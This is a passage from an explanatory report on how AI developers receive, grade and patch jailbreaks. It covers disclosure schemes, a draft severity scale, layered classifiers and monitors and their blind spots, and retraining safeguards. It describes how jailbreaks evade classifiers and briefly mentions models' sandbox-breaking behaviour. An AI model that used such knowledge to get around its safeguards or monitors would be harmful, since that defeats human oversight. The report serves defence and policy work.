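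4. When that period ends, it helps the finder publish and pays her from a fund that the developers provide. It also publishes figures on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to repair them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, which has received reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs among the affected companies since 1988. A clearinghouse would spare finders from contacting each company and would stop developers from grading themselves. But it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for many models, which would attract thieves, and it would depend on money and cooperation from the companies it assesses.

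*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving the work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on other developers' models and authorise publication. Government testers could settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5 with evidence rather than phone calls. But developers might be slower to volunteer reports of jailbreaks to a government that recently forced a model offline, and companies and people who find jailbreaks outside the United States might not want to report to its intelligence services.

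A small part of this system already exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns a finder's answers into one standard report for several recipients. Finders must answer six questions and can answer up to about 30, but they see only the ones that fit their case. This is a compromise between finders, who want short forms, and developers, who want detail. When the tool launched on July 1, 2026, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations, but finders could download the report and send it to the others themselves.

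One of the connected systems belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, specialists there review the reports they receive from FLARE-AI and, if they warrant action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC had handled jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. Its public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked on several companies' services.

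### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak is in one respect easier to deal with than a software flaw, because Anthropic and OpenAI can change their models' safeguards for everyone at once, while each library has to install a patch for itself.

However, coordinated disclosure assumes that publication becomes reasonably safe after a repair, and developers may never be able to repair a jailbreak completely. Anthropic's new classifier still failed to block Amazon's technique in a small fraction of cases. If the prompts were published, attackers could use them to look for variations that still worked. They might also work on models from developers who had not heard of the problem, or on downloaded copies of open-weight models, which no developer can update.

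Someone who finds a jailbreak has to consider every model it might affect before publishing. She can usually say early on what kind of information the jailbreak exposed and how the developer responded. She should withhold the prompts until the affected developers have tested their repairs, and the prompts for some jailbreaks may never be safe to publish.

If finders have to wait until a repair is complete, a developer could keep them silent indefinitely. A fixed deadline for publishing a general description would prevent this. Anthropic holds software maintainers to such a deadline, but for flaws in its own systems it asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline. Anthropic argues that different models now find the same software flaws. This argument may also apply to jailbreaks, since different people can discover the same technique.

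### What Anthropic promised, and what it has done

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple a power grid, it promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards with it, and give officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anthropic said it would also join the government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump's June 2 executive order established.

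Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme it announced that day, but there is little public evidence on whether it has kept its other promises. Although notices to the government could well be confidential, Anthropic could say how many it has sent, and whether the monitoring team is operating, without revealing any jailbreak.

A complaint from late 2026 raises doubts about how Anthropic handles reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a researcher who told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. In November, a few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one and found that the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer when he reported this. The jailbreak shares its name with one in CERT/CC's note of April 2025, so it may have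 been public for about 19 months by then.

His account is one-sided, and it concerns instructions for drugs and weapons rather than software flaws. He may also have used a channel that the new team does not monitor. Still, a developer can easily rerun the exact prompts from an old report, and Anthropic could answer the complaint by doing so and publishing the result.

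## Judging how serious a bypass is

A developer that receives a report of a bypass has to decide how urgently to respond. Security teams call this triage. A developer that overrates a minor bypass may block useful work for little benefit, and one that underrates a serious bypass gives attackers longer to use it.

### From the report to a decision

The developer starts by reproducing the bypass, sending the same prompts to the same version of the model at the same level of access. A few failed attempts don't rule out a bypass, because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

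The next step is to check that the output is correct and useful, since models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist. For the library website, the developer could run a test copy and try to view another member's loans. If a jailbroken model listed 50 suspected flaws and only two were real, an attacker would need an expert to find the real ones. This protection weakens as models get better at checking their own work. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced crashes it had caused in real software and explained what had gone wrong, though it still struggled to judge which leads deserved more effort.

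If the output is sound, the developer gives the same code to other models and to ordinary security scanners, as Anthropic did with the flaws in Amazon's report. It should record how often each tool succeeds and what each success costs. It should also try the method on harder code than the finder used, to see whether the jailbreak reveals flaws the other tools miss.

The developer then tries the same bypass on other restricted tasks to measure how widely it works. It can test short examples before long tasks, as OpenAI did. The developer can use the results to decide how urgently to respond. But if attackers are already using the bypass, the developer should temporarily restrict the model while it finishes the assessment.

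### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to describe a jailbreak in the same terms, which they had failed to do with Fable 5. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

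Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. A count of jailbreaks is therefore nearly meaningless without their levels.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would have severe consequences |
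| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

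Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use may still produce something that a security expert could not have made alone.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, subject to two rules. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. In all other cases, assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

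- One output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, because it relies on a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when an attacker combines it with others that the developer has not yet dealt with.

The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing grade after calculating it, but the developer can still choose low scores in the first place.

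The rule about zero gain makes the comparison with other tools the most important part of the assessment. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in Amazon's report would score at or near zero for capability gain, but the published comparison covered only the flaws in that report. Assessors should give a zero only after trying the jailbreak on difficult code.

The industry's Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a proposed rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). These resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The same jailbreak could receive different grades under different scales or versions, so any quoted severity grade should come with the name of the scale and its version.

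### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the scale treats capability gain. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a severe grade.

If someone jailbreaks a current model into finding the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak receives CJS-0. The answer is the same in both years, but the baseline (the tools and information attackers already have) has changed.

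The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about abilities in general, noting that one considered advanced today may later become commonplace in defence. Developers should therefore date each grade and repeat the comparison before reusing an old grade for a new report.

A grade of zero means that the jailbreak adds no danger, though the software flaw may still be dangerous to organisations that have not installed the patch. A jailbreak can score zero even if it breaks the developer's rules. For example, if a jailbreak got Fable 5 to write an exploit that attackers could already download, the safeguard would have failed, but the attacker would have gained nothing.

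### What attackers can get elsewhere

The baseline rose sharply in September 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits without human direction. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

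Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and benefits when a rival looks careless, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. Only about five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with this kind of ability, and had restricted it to selected defenders. A jailbreak that exposed such an ability in spring would have scored high for capability gain. To earn the same score now, a jailbreak would have to expose something that GLM-5.3 cannot do, or can do only much more slowly or less reliably.

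Real attackers use these alternatives. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

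Cheap open models clearly belong in the baseline, but resold access to restricted models is harder to classify. If an assessor counted stolen accounts sold to criminals as an existing tool, almost any jailbreak that exposed the restricted model's abilities would score zero, since some attackers could supposedly get those abilities already. Anthropic compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources", which seems to exclude stolen accounts. Resale may even make a jailbreak more urgent to fix, because people the developer has banned can buy another account and use the jailbreak there.

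Models with weak safeguards raise a similar problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers cheaply broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker can treat the security information in those models as available. It would make sense to include them in the comparison and state the cost of jailbreaking them, instead of assuming that their safeguards will hold.

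The centre's observation about speed also matters for scoring. If attackers gain mainly by working faster, a developer can't conclude that the capability gain is low just because a weaker model eventually finds the same flaw. A jailbreak that lets an expert do a month's work in an afternoon could deserve a high score even though the expert would have succeeded without it.

When a powerful open model appears, bypasses of Fable 5 and its successors become less severe on the CJS scale, even though attackers as a group become more capable. The grade is useful for deciding how hard a developer should work to stop one jailbreak, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the public faces.

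### Why OpenAI gives priority to universal jailbreaks

OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks and tests for breadth first, because without a universal jailbreak, an attacker would need a new one at each of the dozens to hundreds of turns in a serious cyberattack. OpenAI expects that repeated jailbreaking would make the model's work worse and require more resources from the attacker. Anthropic's scheme treats breadth as one of four axes.

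OpenAI's priorities follow from the three catastrophes it most wants to prevent:

- an intrusion into industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power stations
- an attack on widely used software through a flaw that lets malicious code spread by itself from computer to computer
- a theft of billions of dollars from international banks

According to OpenAI, the groups that might attempt these attacks, such as mid-sized states and criminal gangs, currently lack some of the skill, time, equipment or money they would need. An assessor can therefore consider whether a jailbreak would supply what such a group lacks. Getting a model to explain one weakness in a bank's website probably would not, but keeping it working through every stage of an intrusion might, because the model would replace skilled staff.

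OpenAI's argument is weakest for self-spreading attacks, because a single answer could reveal a flaw that such an attack could use. A developer that follows OpenAI's approach would need an exception, like Anthropic's, for any single output that is especially dangerous.

The argument also depends on attackers having to find each narrow jailbreak for themselves. If they shared a collection of narrow jailbreaks, an attacker could look up the right one for each step, and the effort required would rise much more slowly.

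The UK AI Security Institute's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that universal jailbreaks are a real danger. Some of the jailbreaks the institute found let the model complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Its testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, although they had grey-box access.

### Whether jailbroken models work worse

Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse, because the model has to deal with a strange prompt as well as the attacker's question. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". If it were always large, developers could rate most jailbreaks as less serious.

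Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic in May. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and had the models answer five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, because a determined attacker would do the same.

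One study measured how much performance a model loses when jailbroken, as a share of its normal score. For example, a model that normally answers 80 questions correctly and answers 72 when jailbroken has lost 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Weaker models often failed to understand complicated jailbreaks, while stronger ones understood them and had enough ability left to answer the question.

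Even after its loss, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who wanted the best answers would therefore have done better to jailbreak Opus 4.6 than to use Sonnet 4.5 normally.

The averages probably understate the problem, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest one, which an automated search produced, evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's score on the harmless questions by only 2%. Searching longer for versions that evaded the classifier better did not make the model's answers worse. Developers therefore can't assume that stronger classifiers will force attackers to accept worse answers.

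The evidence is less clear for the long tasks that matter most in cyberattacks. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning, with an average loss across all the models of 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a long, multi-step biology task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. If losses of that size were normal in security work, many jailbreaks would be of little use for a long attack.

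For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive security, and OpenAI's best automatically discovered jailbreak barely reduced Sol's score on CyberGym when nothing blocked it. The most likely explanation is that jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they impair a model, and that skilled testers choose ones that leave its work intact, as attackers would.

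Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and did not test security questions, so their percentages should not be applied directly to a security jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Their advice still applies to other models and tasks, which is that an assessor should test a jailbreak on the model and kind of task in question before assuming that it makes the model less useful. To do this, the developer can switch off the classifiers on a copy of the model, so that blocked answers do not count as poor ones, and give it the same security tasks with and without the jailbreak.

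### Where the scale could mislead

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems that security teams already use for software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to install a patch immediately.

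Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood in one number, which can hide important differences. A jailbreak that helps attackers slightly but is broad, easy to use and public could score higher than one that gives experts a dangerous new ability but is narrow, difficult and secret. The first may well need the faster response, since people can use it today, but the second reveals a more worrying gap in the safeguards. Developers should publish the four scores along with the level so that readers can tell these cases apart.

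A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability either because it took months of specialist work to find or because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. One that a tester found in an afternoon and disclosed only to the developer could therefore get the same score as one that took half a year, even though attackers might also find it in an afternoon. The zero is reasonable as an estimate of how many people know the technique today, but it could become wrong without warning. An assessor should record how long the tester took and what she could see of the safeguards, and rescore the jailbreak if anyone publishes it.

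This also gives developers another reason to favour strict confidentiality agreements, which already protect them from embarrassment. Under the draft scale, a bypass would get a lower official severity rating if its finder kept quiet about it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the incentive developers have to play down jailbreaks of their own products. A numerical scale does not remove that incentive, because developers do the scoring themselves. They choose which models to compare, how many attempts to allow and which code to use, and the assessment ends if they score capability gain as zero. Outsiders can recalculate a CVSS score from the published details of a flaw, but if a jailbreak's prompts and output are secret, somebody independent with access to them, such as CAISI, would have to repeat the comparison.

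A developer that is slow to grade reports can benefit from the delay. If it grades a report months after receiving it, weaker models may have caught up, and a jailbreak that was serious on arrival may score zero. GLM-5.3 is an example of how quickly models can catch up. Grading each report against the tools available on the day it arrived would remove this advantage. The developer could add a second grade against current tools when deciding what to do next.

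Several minor jailbreaks may also be serious in combination. If ten people each report a jailbreak that works on a different step of an attack, each report might be graded low because it is narrow, yet an attacker who had all ten jailbreaks could complete the attack. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level when jailbreaks are more dangerous together, but somebody has to notice the connection, which is difficult if different staff handle the reports or the developer has closed some of them as informational. It is also unclear from the draft whether assessors can raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero. It would be safer to keep such reports on file and search them whenever a related one arrives.

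### What each level is meant to trigger

A severity grade is most useful when it commits the developer to a response. Anthropic has published only part of that commitment:

| Severity | Published response |
|---|---|
| The most severe class, presumably CJS-4 | Begin temporary countermeasures as soon as staff confirm the severity |
| "Significant" jailbreaks, with no level given | Investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing |
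| Less severe jailbreaks | No response time |

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already in use against power grids or banks, but none of the four axes measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak. A fairly narrow jailbreak that attackers were using to great effect could therefore get a provisional level too low to trigger the strongest response until an assessor raised it. Anthropic could avoid this by automatically assigning the highest level to any jailbreak with confirmed use in a serious attack.

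The promise to act once staff confirm the severity also sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. If reproducing the jailbreak and comparing models took two weeks, Anthropic could leave the jailbreak working for that time without breaking its promise. A deadline for the assessment would limit this delay.

The levels in between probably matter more in practice, since Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, which it usually considers low to moderate in severity. Someone whose report is rated CJS-2 cannot tell from the rating whether Anthropic will respond in a day or in three months. Anthropic could set separate deadlines at each level for the first countermeasure and the full repair, much as its disclosure deadlines for software flaws already vary with severity.

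## Changing the safeguards after a bypass is confirmed

The company behind the library website can repair its missing check by adding a few lines of code that ask for a PIN, and the site then blocks anyone who doesn't have one. A developer can't stop a jailbreak by correcting a few faulty lines, because models and classifiers get their behaviour from training, which spreads it across millions or billions of numbers. A safeguard patch, a change to a model's safeguards meant to stop a known bypass, can therefore only make the system more likely to block certain requests.

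As a result, a safeguard patch usually leaves some of the problem in place and creates a new one, unlike the library's PIN check, which stops every wrong PIN and accepts every right one. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but not all, and it interrupts more ordinary programming than before.

### Five changes, from fastest to slowest

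A developer can respond to a confirmed bypass in several ways. The speed given below for each is an estimate based on how the change works and on a few public cases.

| Change | Likely speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict an account or switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | One user, or everyone who uses the feature | Honest users lose the service too |
| Lower the threshold at which a classifier blocks | Hours | Everything the classifier reads | More false positives on all kinds of request |
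| Send more requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing already exists | The kinds of request the developer selects | Worse answers, from a model that may be easier to attack |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and similar requests | False positives on harmless requests that look similar |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Every use of the new version | Refusals may change on unrelated subjects |

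Suspending an account stops one person without affecting other users, but it does little against a jailbreak that other people know, and the suspended user may open or buy another account. Disabling a feature affects more users. For example, if a jailbreak worked only when the model ran tools by itself for hours, the developer could disable long tasks until it had a better repair. The most extreme form of this approach is to withdraw the model completely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, within about five hours of receiving the government's letter.

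Changing a threshold is nearly as quick. A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the developer blocks everything above a chosen score. Lowering that score from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, means changing one number. Anthropic can adjust the size of its safety margin, which has the same effect. But a lower threshold stops a jailbreak only if the jailbroken requests score between the old and new values. If they are disguised well enough to score 0.1, the change will annoy users without stopping the jailbreak. The developer should therefore check the scores of the reported prompts before changing the threshold.

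Sending requests to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. A developer could temporarily widen this routing, for instance to cover all repairs to large codebases, but the weaker model then becomes a target too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Before relying on a fallback, a developer should try the reported jailbreak on that model too.

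The developer also has to decide whether to tell users about the switch. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards on requests about AI development. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within days, Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong choice, apologised and made the fallback visible. A developer rushing to fix a bypass will also be tempted to hide the change, because attackers find it harder to study a patch they can't see. However, honest users would not know why their answers had become worse, and testers could attribute the weaker model's answers to the stronger one.

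Retraining the model takes longest, because new weights can change its behaviour on any subject and the developer has to repeat its tests. Afterwards, though, the model can itself refuse requests that the classifiers miss. Such training can reduce one kind of error while increasing another, as OpenAI's figures for biology show. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples near the boundary between requests the model should refuse and those it should answer. The share of harmless test requests that the model wrongly refused fell from 8.3% for GPT-5.5 to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI calls this increase a slight regression, and its monitors may still catch those answers, but a developer that retrained a model to stop one jailbreak could easily cause a similar change elsewhere.

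A developer will probably combine these measures, starting with a quick, crude one and removing it when a retrained classifier is ready. The developer should decide in advance when to review the temporary measure. Otherwise the extra blocking can remain for months, because most of the users it affects won't know what changed and so are unlikely to report it.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

To choose the right change, the developer has to know which safeguard failed. OpenAI has described the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in enough detail to show how this works. A request for dangerous security help can meet four obstacles:

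1. The model may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to.
2. While the model writes an answer, activation classifiers read its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer before the user sees more of it.
3. A fast topic filter determines whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology and chemistry at all. Conversations on other subjects need no further check.
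4. A slower monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, examines whatever the faster systems flag. It works out which category of OpenAI's rules the answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers. If it finds a paused answer harmless, the answer continues.

The topic filter and the safety reasoner cover all three GPT-5.6 models. The activation classifiers that can pause an answer protect only Sol and Terra, and only in higher-risk uses. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because internal activity differs between models, so repairing Sol's would not improve the safeguards on Terra or Luna, the cheapest of the three.

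This arrangement saves time and computing power because the safety reasoner examines only a small part of the traffic, but the reasoner can't block what the faster systems fail to flag. Suppose the filter flags 90% of harmful conversations and the reasoner correctly judges 90% of those it receives. Together they stop 81%, which is fewer than either would stop alone if it examined everything. Two independent safeguards that each catch 90% and can each block a request by themselves would stop 99%. The protection a system gets from having many layers therefore depends partly on whether each layer can block a request or only pass it on.

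After confirming a jailbreak, the developer can send it through the system again and see where the defence failed:

| What the developer observes | What it should probably change |
|---|---|
| No fast classifier flagged the conversation | The fast classifiers, since the safety reasoner never received it |
| The safety reasoner received the answer and judged it harmless | The reasoner's training or its written policy |
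| The reasoner blocked the answer after the user had read the dangerous part | The activation classifier, so that it pauses earlier |
| Every part worked as designed | The rules, if the developer now wants to block such answers |
| The model complied and only the outer systems stopped it | The model's own training, in a later version |

OpenAI's outside testers could make much of this diagnosis themselves, thanks to their grey-box access.

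Changing the reasoner may be quicker than the table of speeds suggests. OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies content according to a written policy that the developer supplies. If the GPT-5.6 reasoner also uses a written policy, OpenAI could correct some mistakes by rewriting a paragraph of it. OpenAI would still have to check what else the new wording blocks.

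The developer also has to decide whether the patch should examine requests, answers or both. The monitoring system flagged 74.9% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult security cases when it checked prompts and 79.8% when it checked the model's output. The higher rate for output makes sense for software flaws, because a request to repair code may look ordinary until the model's answer reveals a serious flaw that nobody knew about.

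### How a developer retrains a classifier

Retraining a classifier starts with written rules for what it should block and what it should allow. Anthropic calls the rules for its classifiers a constitution. If a bypass exploited an area that the rules omit or describe vaguely, the people and models that label the training examples will label it inconsistently, and the classifier will learn those inconsistencies.

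The developer then collects or generates many new examples of the behaviour to block, varying the programming language, length and style. A classifier trained on only a handful of reported conversations may learn their wording rather than the behaviour.

The training data also needs harmless counterexamples, and the more closely they resemble the harmful examples, the more useful they are. If the bypass used requests for code repair, the data should include plenty of legitimate repair requests, such as a programmer asking for help with the library's missing PIN check. Without them, the classifier could most easily separate the two groups by treating every repair request as suspicious. For dual-use work, some harmful and harmless requests may be word for word the same. More training data can't separate those, so the developer has to decide whether to refuse the harmless requests or answer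 the harmful ones.

After training the new classifier, the developer tests it on examples kept out of the training data. If the results are good enough, the developer replaces the old classifier on its servers with the new one.

The idea of repairing safeguards quickly from a few examples goes back to 2024, when a team that included Anthropic researchers proposed an approach it called rapid response. A developer would watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appeared, instead of trying to build a model that nobody could jailbreak. The team had a language model write many similar jailbreaks from as little as one example, then used them to train a classifier. The experiments used the models and jailbreaks of that time, well before models could search large programs for flaws on their own.

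Developers have since made responding to reports part of their normal work. OpenAI has a team that, it says, reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protection against them and tests again. Developers also search for jailbreaks before anyone reports them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older graphics chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it used the results to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to continue these searches after the release.

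Anthropic meanwhile developed classifiers that it trains from a constitution, but the early results were impractical. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris quotes Anthropic's own research on a prototype that "refused too many harmless queries" and needed a lot of computing power. Much of the later work has gone into reducing these two problems while keeping the protection.

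### The August revision of the biology classifier

The best public account of retraining a safeguard concerns biology, where Anthropic was correcting too much blocking rather than too little. Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked, for much the same reason that it had a wide safety margin in security. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

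Anthropic had reason to be careful, because harmful and useful biology overlap. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A malicious user can present dangerous work as this kind of research.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, so that the classifier would allow them. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. On August 7, it announced that biology-related fallbacks, in which Fable 5 switches to another model, had dropped by about 85% in its tests across its products.

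Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so professional researchers and drug developers still could not use it for much of their work.

Anthropic says the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. Raising the blocking threshold far enough could also reduce fallbacks by 85%, but it would let more harmful requests through. The description of the process supports Anthropic's claim, because new rules and training data can make the classifier more accurate in a way that a new threshold can't. But Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed before and after the change, and outsiders would need both numbers to tell how much of the reduction came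 from better accuracy.

The method should work for security too, though probably less well. Many harmless biology questions belong to recognisable groups, such as questions about cholesterol results, which look quite unlike questions about modifying a virus. Harmless security requests are harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

### A million requests

False positives matter so much because misuse is rare. In an invented example, a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

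| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. It misses only one harmful request, but it blocks 101 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocks, so fewer than 1% of blocked requests are harmful.

Suppose someone then finds a jailbreak that explains the one missed request, and the developer retrains the filter. The new version catches all 100 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1.5% of harmless requests instead of 1%. It therefore blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed answer would have been.

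The filter blocks far fewer harmless requests if the developer first narrows down which requests it checks. A quick check might pick out 10,000 of the million requests, including all 100 harmful ones. If the developer applied the original filter only to those 10,000, it would still catch 99 harmful requests but would block only 99 harmless ones, so half of its blocks would be correct. OpenAI's topic filter does this by removing unrelated conversations before the safety reasoner makes a decision. Checks on accounts can help for the same reason, if misuse is more concentrated in the accounts a developer singles out.

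The example also shows why a developer shouldn't ban people for a single blocked request. If every request came from a different person, 9,999 of the 10,098 people banned would have done nothing wrong. Staff would need about 168 hours to read all the blocked requests at one minute each.

### Account enforcement and patterns across conversations

A developer can learn more from an account's history than from one message. After a bypass, it can use account reviews like OpenAI's to look for people who repeatedly try the reported technique. These reviews give some protection while the developer trains a new classifier, and may catch people who keep trying variations afterwards.

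Repeated warnings are stronger evidence of misuse than one warning, but weaker than they first appear, because false positives affect the same people repeatedly. Someone who tests security for a living sends suspicious-looking requests all day and could receive ten false warnings in a week, which would hardly ever happen to an honest user if false positives were random. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is a coarse tool and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

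Many people also reach a model through another company's product, which may use one account for all of them. Suppose a firm uses OpenAI's API to offer a programming assistant to 10,000 customers, and one of them uses a jailbreak. If OpenAI can see only the firm's account, it must tolerate the misuse or restrict everybody. The firm can attach an identifier for each customer to its requests, which lets OpenAI act against only the customer responsible. The identifier is optional, so OpenAI depends on the firm to include it.

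To find attacks spread over several conversations, developers may have to store those conversations for a time, and customers with confidential code may object. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the research firm Forrester observed that Anthropic's compulsory 30-day storage had brought safety monitoring close to potential government access. Anthropic responded to customers' concerns in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep the customer's content.

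After a repair, a developer can also search stored conversations for earlier uses of the newly reported jailbreak and find out whether anyone obtained dangerous information before the patch. If it has kept no conversations, it can only watch for the technique from then on. Customers who ask for zero retention may be giving up this check.

### Trusted access for defenders

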